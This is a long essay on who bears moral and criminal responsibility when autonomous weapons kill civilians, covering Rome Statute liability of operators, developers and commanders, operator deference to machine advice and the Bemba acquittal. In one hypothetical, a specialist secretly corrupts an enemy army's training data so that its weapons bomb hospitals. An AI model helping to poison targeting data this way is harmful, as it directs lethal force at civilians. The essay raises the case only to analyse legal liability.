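Himmelreich thinks that a person who controls the risk of an outcome has enough control to be responsible for it. He imagines a killer with two captives who starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Since the killer has bad intentions and a commander may not, Himmelreich adds a second example, in which the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue and both the injured climber and a ranger die. Even if the decision was reasonable, the leader has to explain it and perhaps apologise, which Himmelreich calls being answerable. The leader is to blame only if there is a further reason, such as recklessness or negligence.

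This is a good reply to the claim that commanders cannot be responsible because they did not choose the target. Sparrow could object that it gives the families of those killed too little. A family can ask the commander why the risk was worth taking, but not why anyone decided to kill their son, because nobody did. However, the relatives of someone killed by a stray shell are in the same position, and Sparrow does not think this makes artillery unethical.

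Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high enough rank could volunteer for this in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A general who had volunteered might insist on better testing, and could resign or apologise if the weapon failed. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone guilty. A mother who confesses to her son's burglary still did not commit it. The idea is therefore more promising for answerability than for criminal punishment.

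Armed forces already hold people accountable for events they did not directly control. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her ship is involved in a negligent collision. The Navy relieves her of command because a captain is responsible for building a crew that acts properly without constant supervision. An army could treat the commander of an autonomous weapon in the same way, without having to prove a crime.

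### Blaming groups

Some deaths may result from many small failings, such as poor training images, a rushed test and an unclear manual, without anyone having done anything seriously wrong. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share out responsibility. Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, thinks that individuals will not be responsible in every case, so he proposes also assigning responsibility to groups within the military-industrial complex (the armed forces and the industry that supplies them) and to the complex as a whole. He argues that this might close the responsibility gap or at least reduce the harm it does.

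Taylor was more doubtful in a 2024 paper about AI in general. Taylor found collective responsibility of limited use because the philosophical models of it either did not fit the situation or did not remove the usual harms of having nobody responsible. In a short reply, Wood (2024) argued that with military weapons there will almost always be a person who is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy them and for everything that follows. Someone surely will have made that decision, but Sparrow asks whether it is fair to hold that person responsible for everything that follows.

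Group responsibility addresses some of the four problems better than others. A company or a defence ministry can pay compensation and change its procedures, but it cannot go to prison, and its members may each conclude that someone else was at fault.

### Missing evidence and unwilling institutions

Filler argues that any gap comes from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice", not from the technology itself. He points out that human decisions in battle have always been hard to reconstruct, because frightened people act on poor information and remember it badly. A machine can record what information it used and which options it rejected, so investigators may learn more from it than from a soldier. But Filler stresses that a record holds no one to account unless a person or institution uses it.

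He also worries that senior leaders will claim that they did not understand the technology or have enough control over it, leaving their juniors to take the blame. That injustice would differ from the one in Sparrow's argument because the wrong person would be held responsible, rather than no one.

Filler is right that better records would help, but only if the weapon is designed to keep them and they survive. A drone with no radio has its only records on board, so if it explodes on impact, the enemy may be the only side able to recover what is left. Even a complete record might show that the software rated a bus as a 97% match for a troop carrier, but not why.

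A single strike may also reveal little about whether anyone was at fault. Simpson and Müller make a similar point about mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. Suppose the drug is acceptable only if no more than one patient in a thousand has them. One hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug meets that standard, because that depends on how many others took it and how many of them hallucinated. Likewise, an investigator who knows that a weapon killed one civilian needs records of its other strikes, which probably only the army that used it will have. This supports the August warning that responsibility will become harder to establish, without assuming, as Sparrow does, that machines have aims of their own.

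Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made a legal version of the argument in their 2015 report *Mind the Gap*. Schieman lists it among the works that have made arguments like Sparrow's "a staple in the literature". The report accepted that a court could convict someone who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. It argued that in other cases it would be hard to convict operators and commanders who had not foreseen the attack. Victims who sued would face further obstacles, including the legal immunity that protects the US military and its contractors from many claims. The two organisations called for a ban on the weapons.

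This version does not require a machine with a mind of its own, so it could apply to a cheap drone. But it depends on current law, which governments could change, for example by setting up a scheme that compensates victims without requiring proof of fault. Human Rights Watch considered this and argued that payment alone is not meaningful accountability, because nobody has to answer for what they did. That is a fair point about blame and punishment, but a family that needs money for medical treatment may care more about the payment.

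### A crowded street and an unforeseeable failure

Suppose a commander knows that a weapon often mistakes buses for troop carriers, but still sends it down a busy shopping street, where it destroys a bus. The commander is to blame for the deaths, even if they cannot explain why the weapon hit that bus and not the one behind it, because they knowingly endangered everyone in the street. Sparrow should agree, because he says that people who use a weapon despite its known limitations take on the responsibility.

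Suppose an army spends two years testing a weapon that attacks mobile radars. It tests the weapon in the desert where it will be used, in every season and against every kind of vehicle found there, with no false alarms. A commander has good reason to think no civilians are nearby and activates the weapon for 20 minutes. A lorry carrying solar panels takes a wrong turn. The sun catches the panels at an unusual angle, the software mistakes them for a radar, and the weapon kills the driver.

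It is hard to see who deserves blame for this. Himmelreich would say the commander could foresee that the weapon might make some mistake, and must answer for taking that risk. But anyone who uses any weapon can foresee that much, so it is not enough for blame. Probably nobody has committed a crime either. The attack may even have been lawful, since that generally depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected. If it was, the driver's death is a tragedy but not an accountability gap, because there is no unlawful harm to account for. The government could still compensate the family. Simpson and Müller similarly think a drug company may owe compensation for a side effect even if it was right to sell the drug.

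An ordinary munition can fail in much the same way. If a fin jams on a well-tested guided bomb and the bomb lands on a farmhouse, people do not usually say that this creates an accountability gap. Sparrow might reply that the bomb missed a target someone had chosen, whereas the autonomous weapon chose the lorry itself. But software that confuses glare with a radar has malfunctioned. It has not made a choice in the sense his argument requires, because it has no purpose of its own that conflicts with its orders. Morally, its error seems no different from a jammed fin.

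The two kinds of failure differ in practice, though. A bomb with a jammed fin may well land on empty ground, whereas a recognition error can guide a weapon accurately onto a civilian. Engineers who recover the fin can probably see what went wrong, but they may be unable to tell why software trained on thousands of pictures made a particular mistake, or whether they have fixed it.

So the army can plead an unforeseeable failure only for a short time. Once it knows about the lorry, it can foresee that the weapon may do the same thing again. If the army keeps using the weapon around solar panels without investigating, whoever makes that decision will be to blame for the next death. If the weapon keeps failing in new ways that its makers did not expect, its unpredictability is a known danger. Filler, like the ICRC, argues that commanders may not use a system they cannot reliably understand, so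 a commander can be at fault for sending the weapon out even if nobody predicted the particular mistake.

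## Criminal responsibility of operators and developers

An operator can be to blame for a death, and can even have broken IHL, without having committed a war crime, because a conviction also requires proof of what the accused knew or intended. Courts have had little chance to apply this requirement in cases involving machines that select targets. In *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), Marta Bo of the Asser Institute wrote that she knew of no prosecutions for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or other AI-enabled targeting systems. She has published several studies of how the existing law, which comes from treaties and from cases about snipers, artillery and militias, might apply.

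### What a prosecutor must prove

Article 8(2)(b) of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes in international armed conflicts. Three of them matter most here:

- (i) intentionally directing attacks against civilians who are not taking a direct part in hostilities
- (ii) intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects
- (iv) intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated

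Directing an attack at civilians or their property is a crime under the Rome Statute even if the attack misses. But under Additional Protocol I, attacking civilians is a grave breach, a crime that states must prosecute, only if it causes death or serious injury.

The crime of launching an excessive attack is harder to prove than a breach of the proportionality rule. A breach of IHL depends on what harm a reasonable commander would have expected, whereas the Statute requires that the accused knew what the attack would do. Under a footnote in the Elements of Crimes, a document adopted by states to guide the judges, the accused must also have personally made the value judgement about excessiveness. A literal reading would acquit a commander who knew that a strike would kill a hundred people and sincerely believed that destroying one lorry justified those deaths. Judges might reject this reading,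 since the footnote also requires them to evaluate the judgement in light of the information the commander had.

The Statute contains no separate crime of indiscriminate attack and no crime of failing to take precautions. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo (2022) considers this a serious omission, because weapons that misidentify targets are more likely to lead to indiscriminate attacks than to deliberate attacks on civilians. Judges have partly filled the gap by treating indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did in the Galić case and the ICC did in the trial of the Congolese militia leader Bosco Ntaganda. Bo finds this approach awkward, because someone who attacks indiscriminately has usually risked civilians' lives rather than deliberately targeted them.

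### Ways of taking part in a crime

Under Article 25 of the Statute, a person can commit a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person. The article also covers anyone who orders or induces a crime, assists it (for example, by supplying the means), or intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose.

An operator who uses an autonomous weapon to kill civilians commits the crime directly, just as they would with a rifle. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) describes a less obvious example, in which a specialist secretly corrupts an enemy army's training data so that its weapons bomb hospitals and shelters. The soldiers who launch those weapons are unaware of the tampering. A prosecutor could charge the specialist with committing the crime through them, because Article 25 allows this even when the people used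 are innocent.

An officer who orders an unlawful strike is liable for ordering it. Separate rules on command responsibility cover superiors who fail to act. Coco notes that a few scholars would punish the AI itself when no human is guilty, but that most reject the idea.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Article 30 of the Statute generally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it, or if they are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Someone who blows up a bus to kill one passenger also intends the deaths of the others. Bo calls this second form of intent practical or virtual certainty.

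Awareness that something *might* happen is probably not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) cites the case of Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader, as confirming that Article 30 excludes recklessness. On this reading, Article 30 also excludes *dolus eventualis*, a concept from civil-law countries that covers someone who foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk. Bo reports that lawyers still disagree about *dolus eventualis*.

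Additional Protocol I instead requires the accused to have acted "wilfully". In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that this word covers both intent and recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. It does not cover mere negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed. The ICC might therefore acquit someone a national court applying the Protocol would convict.

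### Three operators with the same weapon

Suppose a type of weapon searches roads for troop carriers. One operator wants to terrorise refugees and changes the target profile to match buses. Another has read test results showing that one in ten of the weapon's strikes hits a bus by mistake, but launches it even though a more reliable piloted drone is available. A third launches an improved version that passed thorough tests on similar roads, and has good reason to think no buses are running. In each case the weapon destroys a bus and kills the passengers.

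| Operator | Rome Statute: intent and knowledge | Additional Protocol I: "wilfully" |
|---|---|---|
| Targets buses on purpose | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knows that one strike in ten hits a bus | Probably not guilty for a single strike | Probably guilty |
| Reasonably trusts a tested weapon | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The weapon's autonomy does not excuse an operator who alters its target profile to attack buses. The altered profile may even help the prosecutor, because it is a written record of what the operator wanted to hit.

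The operator who ignored the test results is the difficult case. Coco describes a similar one, in which a general under pressure for results dismisses reports that a weapon has mistaken civilians for combatants, and the weapon then destroys a school. A 10% chance of hitting a bus is far from virtual certainty, so the ICC would probably acquit the operator of attacking civilians. But the operator consciously took a serious risk that another weapon would have reduced, which looks like recklessness under the Protocol.

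The result may change if the operator launches many weapons. If each of 50 weapons has a 10% chance of hitting a bus, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one hits a bus is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. The operator can be virtually certain that civilians will die, without knowing which weapon will kill them. A defence lawyer could reply that the operator directed all 50 weapons at troop carriers, so the dead passengers would be incidental casualties, and the launch would be a crime only if the operator knew that the harm would be clearly excessive. No court has had to choose between these arguments in a case about autonomous weapons.

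An operator might also be virtually certain that a single weapon will fail. Coco mentions the argument that someone has the required knowledge if they use a system trained in one environment in another where it predictably fails. Knowing only that software generally does worse in unfamiliar places would hardly be enough. A prosecutor would need more specific evidence, such as test results from similar terrain that the operator had read.

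An operator who reasonably trusted a tested weapon would not be guilty under either standard, nor would a careless operator who never opened the test report, because that is negligence. The army could punish the careless operator for neglecting their duty, but their conduct would not be a war crime under either treaty.

### Whether taking a risk should be enough

In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap*, Bo (2021) argues that the ICC's crime of attacking civilians would work better if it covered people who knowingly accept the risk of killing civilians, but concludes that this would help only in specific circumstances. In most cases where people and machines select targets together, the machine affects what the person perceives and understands, so the person may lack the mental state that even this lower standard requires.

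Kevin Jon Heller doubts that autonomous weapons create a special problem. As Bo recounts in a 2025 reply to him, Heller points out that a soldier commits no crime if he attacks a civilian vehicle he sincerely believes to be an enemy tank, or if his normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller thinks an accountability gap caused by autonomous weapons would matter only if it were larger than the existing one, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

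Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable. Armies may call civilian deaths mistakes when the fault lies in the whole process of choosing targets. The analyst who estimated the casualties can blame pressure from the commander, and the commander can blame the analyst's information. Bo also doubts that anyone can compare machine errors with human ones, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking.

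Heller is right that courts already acquit people who make honest mistakes. But autonomous weapons could make recklessness easier to prove in some cases, provided the army tests them and shares the results with operators. Testing can give an army an error rate for its software, which it rarely has for its soldiers' ability to identify targets. Once an operator has seen that rate, it is harder to attribute a later misidentification to bad luck.

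Making recklessness sufficient for criminal liability at the ICC would not make every risky attack a crime. Almost any attack near civilians carries some danger, and IHL permits many of them, so a court would have to decide whether the risk was justified. Someone who had no better weapon and was attacking an important target might be able to justify it. Crootof (2016) argues in *War Torts* that autonomous weapons will inevitably cause serious violations without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, and that nobody should face criminal punishment for those violations.

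An operator may also do wrong after launch, by failing to stop a weapon they can see approaching a bus. The Statute's crimes involve directing or launching an attack, and Bo reports that scholars are divided on whether a person can commit them by doing nothing. The drafters considered a general provision on omissions but deleted it. Article 86 of the Protocol is clearer, because it requires states to repress grave breaches that result from failing to act when under a duty to do so. Even then, the operator must have been able to act, and someone with half a second to understand the picture and press a button may not have been.

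### How far people defer to machines

Some operators will approve or supervise attacks instead of aiming weapons themselves, so their guilt may depend on how they treat a machine's advice. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to such advice. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little more knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short training course might therefore make operators more confident in a system without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

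Colin Holbrook and colleagues found stronger deference in experiments with more than 500 people, also published in 2024. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked with symbols for enemies or allies. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to decide from memory whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave advice, which was in fact random, and participants could change their decision. When the advice contradicted their decision, they reversed it in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

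The participants in these studies were not trained targeting officers, and their mistakes could not have killed anyone. Real officers may be more careful, but they may also be more tired and have hundreds of targets to review. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that an interface may not show users how unreliable its information is. An officer who wants to question a recommendation may then have nothing to check it against.

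### Approving a target in 20 seconds

The best-known reported example is Lavender, a decision-support system that Israel used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In 2024 the magazine +972 quoted a source who said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" for its output. The source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. The magazine also reported that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army disputed the account, describing the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and saying that analysts had to examine each target independently.

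If +972's account is accurate, the officer who approved a strike would be easy to identify but hard to convict at the ICC. An officer who trusted the program believed the person was a militant, and knowing of a one-in-ten chance of error is not the same as knowing this person was a civilian. Recklessness fits better if the officer knew about the errors and skipped checks that could have caught them. But recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and an officer who trusted the program completely might no longer have thought about it. Deference to the program can therefore make civilian deaths more likely while reducing the officer's criminal guilt.

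A better defendant might be whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use time pressure it created to excuse skipping precautions. This reading of IHL is persuasive, but failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime. A prosecutor would have to argue that a senior officer who knew the error rate and arranged for thousands of quick approvals was virtually certain that some of the people killed would be civilians. The defence would reply that every strike was aimed at a suspected militant.

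Courts might find it easier to blame the person closest to the strike. Bo cites research on aviation accidents, which found that responsibility stayed focused on pilots even as automated systems did more of the flying.

### Developers

Developers decide what an autonomous weapon recognises as a target, so *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (Winter, 2021) argues that they should bear more of the responsibility as soldiers lose control. A developer who deliberately programs a weapon to kill civilians could be guilty as a perpetrator. Winter thinks this will seldom happen, because developers have little to gain and their colleagues would probably notice. A developer is more likely to write flawed software in good faith, or to supply good software to an army that misuses it.

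Years may pass between writing the code and the crime, and many other people contribute in the meantime. Showing that the deaths would not have happened without the software is not enough to hold its programmer responsible, since the same may be true of the weapon's other parts. Bo (2024), in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, proposes two further conditions: that the programmer could have foreseen the risk, and that preventing it was part of their job. A programmer who knew that the software confused buses with troop carriers and hid this from the army would probably meet both. If the software instead failed because someone else had mislabelled the training pictures, the programmer might meet neither.

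The programmer's state of mind would still matter. Bo notes that a programmer's negligence cannot be a war crime, although negligence can be a crime under national law when a self-driving car kills someone. Even in car cases, prosecutors may focus on the user. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors dropped their investigation of the company. Federal investigators then found failings by both Uber and the car's safety driver, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

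War crimes must also take place in the context of an armed conflict and be connected with it, which is a problem for prosecuting developers who finish their work in peacetime. Bo suggests that a programmer's control continues for as long as their decisions shape what the weapon does, so that control may extend into a later war. This is a generous reading, because by then the programmer may have changed jobs and be unable to alter anything. Developers who update the software during the war are much easier to connect with it. Charging someone with assisting a crime may also be easier than charging them with committing it, since the main crime would clearly have taken place in the war even if the help came earlier.

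Hassan and Osman argue in *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility* that people who provide the means for such crimes are highly likely to be responsible under Article 25(3)(c). But that provision covers only those who help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A company that sells weapons for profit, knowing that its customer may bomb civilians, can argue that facilitating the crime was not its purpose. The ICC could try the company's managers, but not the company itself.

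Other courts have accepted knowledge as enough. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two men to death for supplying Zyklon B to the SS when they knew it was being used to murder prisoners. Winter doubts that developers could be liable in a similar way, and cites a 1999 Yugoslavia tribunal ruling that referred to help "specifically directed" at a particular crime. But the tribunal's appeal judges held in 2014 that specific direction was not required, which weakens that support. Even where knowledge is enough, a developer would have to know more than that armies sometimes misuse weapons.

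Winter's preferred solution is joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the Yugoslavia tribunal developed. In its broadest form, people who share a criminal plan can be liable for crimes outside the plan that they could foresee. But a team building a weapon for lawful use has no criminal plan. The Rome Statute also lacks an equivalent of this broad form, so the doctrine would be of little use at the ICC.

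In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) suggest that courts recognise AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators" to extend the liability of accessories. This might help when no human committed the main crime, but a prosecutor should still have to prove what the human accessory knew, because otherwise the developer would be liable without fault.

### Possible prosecutions over the Zaporizhzhia strike

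Because Ukraine is a member of the ICC, the court could try Russians for a war crime in Zaporizhzhia. When Ukraine joined, it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals, but this does not protect Russians.

The simplest charge would be directing an attack at a civilian object. The prosecutor would have to prove that the petrol station was civilian and that the accused knew the facts that made it so. As under the rule of distinction, neither the software's selection of a tank nor the crash into a wall would be a defence.

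Other attacks would help show that this one was deliberate. *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight, Kills 3* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported strikes on petrol stations in the Dnipropetrovsk and Zaporizhzhia regions five days earlier. On 6 July itself, ZN.UA's *Від ранку росіяни завдають ударів по АЗС у Запоріжжі* reported that Russian forces had been hitting petrol stations in the city of Zaporizhzhia since the morning.

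Such a pattern is better evidence against the people who planned the campaign than against whoever launched this drone. Superiors may have told the operator that the station was fuelling Ukrainian tanks. An operator who believed them did not intend to attack a civilian object. Under the Rome Statute, an honest mistake can be a defence even if it was careless. The planners would find it harder to claim that they were mistaken about dozens of stations.

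In 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for four Russian officials and commanders, including former defence minister Sergei Shoigu, over a comparable campaign of strikes on Ukraine's power grid. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes were directed at civilian objects. For any installations that were military objectives, they considered the expected civilian harm clearly excessive. A prosecutor could bring the same two charges over the petrol stations without first having to settle whether each station was supplying the army.

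The drone's developers may be more exposed to prosecution than most weapons developers, because someone who trains a drone to find propane tanks can probably guess that it will attack petrol stations, whereas someone who writes software to recognise armoured vehicles learns little about whether an army will use it lawfully. The code that Meduza describes could therefore be evidence of what the developers knew. If they also saw results from earlier test flights over the city, they might have known that customers were in danger. They could still say that they expected the army to attack only stations that supplied Ukrainian troops. The case is much weaker against the people who made the computer, a general-purpose product that Ruberry reports is available through resale markets.

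A court would also need proof that the code came from this drone and that nobody had altered it. In December 2025 the ICC prosecutor published a policy on crimes committed by cyber means. According to the American Society of International Law, the prosecutor's office commits in the policy to improving its technical capacity and acknowledges the need to understand how autonomous AI affects responsibility.

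The ICC cannot hold a trial without the accused, and Russia does not hand over suspects. Ukrainian courts can try people in their absence. They may also be able to convict someone who was not certain of the outcome, because Ukraine's criminal code counts foreseeing a harmful result and consciously allowing it as a form of intent. But prosecutors would first have to identify who launched the drone.

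## Command responsibility when the weapon is a machine

Prosecutors who cannot name the crew that launched a drone may still be able to charge the crew's commander. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* distinguishes two grounds. A commander who ordered the unlawful attack is directly liable if they had the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. A commander may also be liable for failing to prevent subordinates from committing a crime, or to punish them for it. The legal doctrine of command responsibility covers only this second ground, though people use the term loosely for both.

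Prosecutors can accuse the same person both of ordering an attack and of failing to control the forces that carried it out. The ICC's 2024 arrest warrant for Sergei Shoigu over the strikes on Ukraine's power grid cites both grounds, the second in addition to the first or as an alternative to it.

Spadaro (2023) argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that command responsibility concerns a commander's power over people and depends on one of those people having committed a crime. In Spadaro's view, it therefore cannot fill an accountability gap when an autonomous weapon kills civilians and nobody meant it to, though some lawyers hope it could.

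### What the doctrine requires

Under *Article 86* (1977) of Additional Protocol I, as published by the ICRC, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of responsibility if they "knew, or had information which should have enabled them to conclude" that it was happening or about to happen, and failed to take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them to the authorities.

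The leading case on who counts as a superior concerns Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. The Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, for his guards' crimes, but acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated local forces, because he had no command over the camp. The judges required "effective control", meaning the material ability to prevent crimes or punish those who commit them. On appeal, the prosecution argued that substantial influence over the guards should be enough. The IRMCT's *Effective control v. substantial influence* records that the appeal judges rejected this for lack of support in state practice and earlier cases.

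The ICTY (2008) held in a later case that official authority over soldiers is a reasonable basis for assuming effective control, but that the prosecution must still prove that control. An officer whose troops ignore every order may therefore escape liability, while someone who runs a unit without holding an official post may be liable.

Courts differ on what the superior must have known. The Yugoslavia tribunal required that the superior either knew of the crimes or had information that put them on notice. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, quoted in the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*, covers military commanders who "should have known". ICC judges at an early stage of the Bemba case read that phrase as a duty to find out. A commander who never asks for reports might avoid liability under the tribunal's test but not under the ICC's.

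The ICC can convict a commander for negligence, although it cannot convict a drone operator for negligently killing civilians. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for prosecution. Article 28 further requires that the crimes result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Judges disagree about what this requirement adds, and it makes little sense when the commander's failure was not punishing a crime that had already happened.

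### Whether a weapon can be a subordinate

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) argues that commanders can be liable for a weapon's acts much as they are for a soldier's. The paper is about software that attacks computer networks, but its reasoning could apply to drones. It points out that soldiers and autonomous weapons both work within a system of command and control and have some freedom in carrying out orders. A commander can give a weapon a task, confine it to an area, monitor it and withdraw it, much as they would a platoon.

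ICC trial judges have listed ten signs of effective control, and Buchan and Tsagourias think most of them fit autonomous weapons. The list includes the power to issue orders, to send forces into battle or withdraw them, and to promote and discipline, as well as whether the commander represents the ideology of the troops' movement. Spadaro replies that several of these make sense only for people, and that the ones that fit an autonomous weapon fit any other weapon too. A general can replace a cannon or restrict where crews fire it, but that doesn't make the cannon a subordinate. Commanders also keep soldiers within the law by training them and threatening to punish them, and neither method works on a machine.

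Spadaro is more convincing about current law. Governments seem to be leaning towards the same view, since the text under discussion in Geneva recognises that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", according to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026).

Even if the analogy were sound, it would be least useful for the weapons that cause most concern. Buchan and Tsagourias admit that effective control is doubtful when a weapon works too fast to supervise or is out of contact. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and could not communicate with its operators once inside the plant. A Molniya without a radio raises the same doubt. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that reasonable commanders would not deploy weapons they cannot control or reliably predict. That may be right, but it is an objection to the decision to use the weapon, and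 it would apply equally if the weapon were a cannon.

### A killing without a crime

Command responsibility also requires a crime by someone other than the commander. An autonomous weapon can kill civilians, but it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. The people who used it may neither have intended to kill those civilians nor have known that it would. Bo notes that such accidents fall outside the definitions of war crimes.

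Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that the outward act should be enough. They compare the weapon to a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. A court might excuse the soldier but could still convict a commander who saw what was happening and did nothing. On this view, a commander who lets a machine attack civilians is liable even though the machine is not guilty of anything.

Spadaro objects that excuses of this kind are exceptional, whereas a machine can never have a guilty mind. Honest mistakes pose another problem for the comparison. A soldier who fires at a bus because he honestly believes it is a troop carrier has not committed a war crime, so his commander has no crime to prevent or punish. If the outward act were enough for machines, the commander would be liable when a drone made the same mistake.

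Spadaro also argues that a commander cannot discipline a weapon or hand it over to a prosecutor, and so cannot have effective control over it. This argument is weaker because the Čelebići test requires the ability to prevent *or* punish, and a commander can often prevent a weapon from attacking by keeping it on the ground. Buchan and Tsagourias add that ICC judges have defined "repress" broadly enough to include restraining or holding back, which could cover repairing a faulty weapon or taking it out of service.

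### When the subordinates are human

Command responsibility applies as usual when people use an autonomous weapon to commit a crime. Suppose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia served only civilians and the drone's crew knew this. Their commander would be liable for having known, or having had reason to know, about the plan and not stopping it when that was possible, or for learning of the attack afterwards and doing nothing. The prosecutor would not need the crew's names if the evidence showed that the crew belonged to the commander's forces.

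According to Spadaro, the doctrine could also reach a developer's superior, but only if the developer was guilty of a war crime. The requirement that a subordinate be guilty becomes harder to meet as weapons become more autonomous, because an operator who knows less about what a weapon will attack is less likely to be guilty. The operator's acquittal would normally protect the commander as well. An army could therefore reduce its senior officers' legal risk by buying weapons that its junior soldiers do not understand.

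### Proposals to extend the doctrine

Buchan and Tsagourias want courts to extend command responsibility by interpretation, but judges may be reluctant. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. A defence lawyer would surely invoke that article, though it does not expressly mention forms of liability such as command responsibility.

States could change the law. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, argue that the current theory of command responsibility will have to shift because AI challenges commanders in ways that earlier "smart" weapons did not. Spadaro mentions suggestions that states amend the Rome Statute, adopt a new treaty, or revise their military manuals and penal codes until customary law follows, but she doubts that any of this is necessary or useful. If the law did not require a guilty human subordinate, she argues,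 it would punish whoever was nominally in control, which violates the principle of no punishment without fault. She cites Crootof, who considers it unjust to convict commanders for a weapon's acts that they could neither predict nor punish.

The ICC can already convict commanders for negligence when a soldier has committed a crime such as murder or rape and the commander's negligence let it happen. If a machine makes an error that nobody intended, the commander's negligence is the only fault. Many countries punish negligent killing, so making it an offence would not be absurd, but it would be hard to justify calling it a war crime alongside deliberate massacres.

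A separate offence of reckless deployment would avoid much of this objection. It could apply to a commander who knows of a serious and unjustified risk that a weapon will attack civilians, uses it or lets others use it anyway, and so causes civilian deaths. The prosecutor would not have to treat the weapon as a subordinate or prove that an operator was guilty. The offence would not punish commanders for unforeseeable attacks, because they must have known of the risk. It would be most useful at the ICC, where awareness of a risk is probably not enough to convict someone of attacking civilians.

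Such an offence would still not cover a commander who never opened the test report. Lawmakers could cover that commander by adding "should have known", but then they would again be punishing negligence. A reasonable compromise might be to make recklessness a crime and leave negligence to military discipline.

### How judges assess what a commander did

Courts have most often applied the doctrine to atrocities by troops, and the acquittal of Jean-Pierre Bemba shows how hard it can be to convict a commander under it. Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese political movement with its own army. From October 2002 to March 2003, his troops fought in the Central African Republic to help its president put down a rebellion, and some of them murdered, raped and robbed civilians. ICC trial judges unanimously convicted him as their commander in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018 the appeal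 judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

Bemba had set up an inquiry, court-martialled seven soldiers, addressed his troops, and written to the UN's representative in the country and to the president of a human rights federation. The trial judges thought these measures grossly inadequate and believed that he mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. In the appeal judgment, *The Prosecutor v. Jean-Pierre Bemba Gombo* (2018), the majority held that this motive did not make his measures any less reasonable. It also found that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating crimes in a foreign country from a distance.

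The majority held that commanders do not have to take every conceivable measure. They may weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each measure and choose the one that disrupts their operations least, as long as they can reasonably expect it to work. Judges have to identify a concrete measure that was available and that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. They must not reason from hindsight or simply list things the commander could have done. The scale of the crimes matters too, because a response that would be inadequate for 500 crimes might be adequate for 20.

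If a commander sets up an independent inquiry, judges may blame the commander for its failings only if they were serious and the commander knew about them and had the authority and practical ability to correct them. This could protect an officer who asks engineers to investigate a faulty weapon and reasonably believes their mistaken answer.

The acquittal drew harsh criticism, including from the dissenting judges, according to a 2018 commentary in International Justice Monitor. One of the three judges in the majority wrote separately and agreed only with the essence of the reasoning, so future judges may not follow all of it.

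Some of Bemba's difficulties would not arise with a weapon. He depended on local authorities for access to witnesses, whereas an officer can often ground a drone the same day without anyone else's permission. But as the Čelebići trial judges said, no court can require a commander to do the impossible. If a drone has no radio, the commander's responsibility therefore depends on what he or she could have done before launch.

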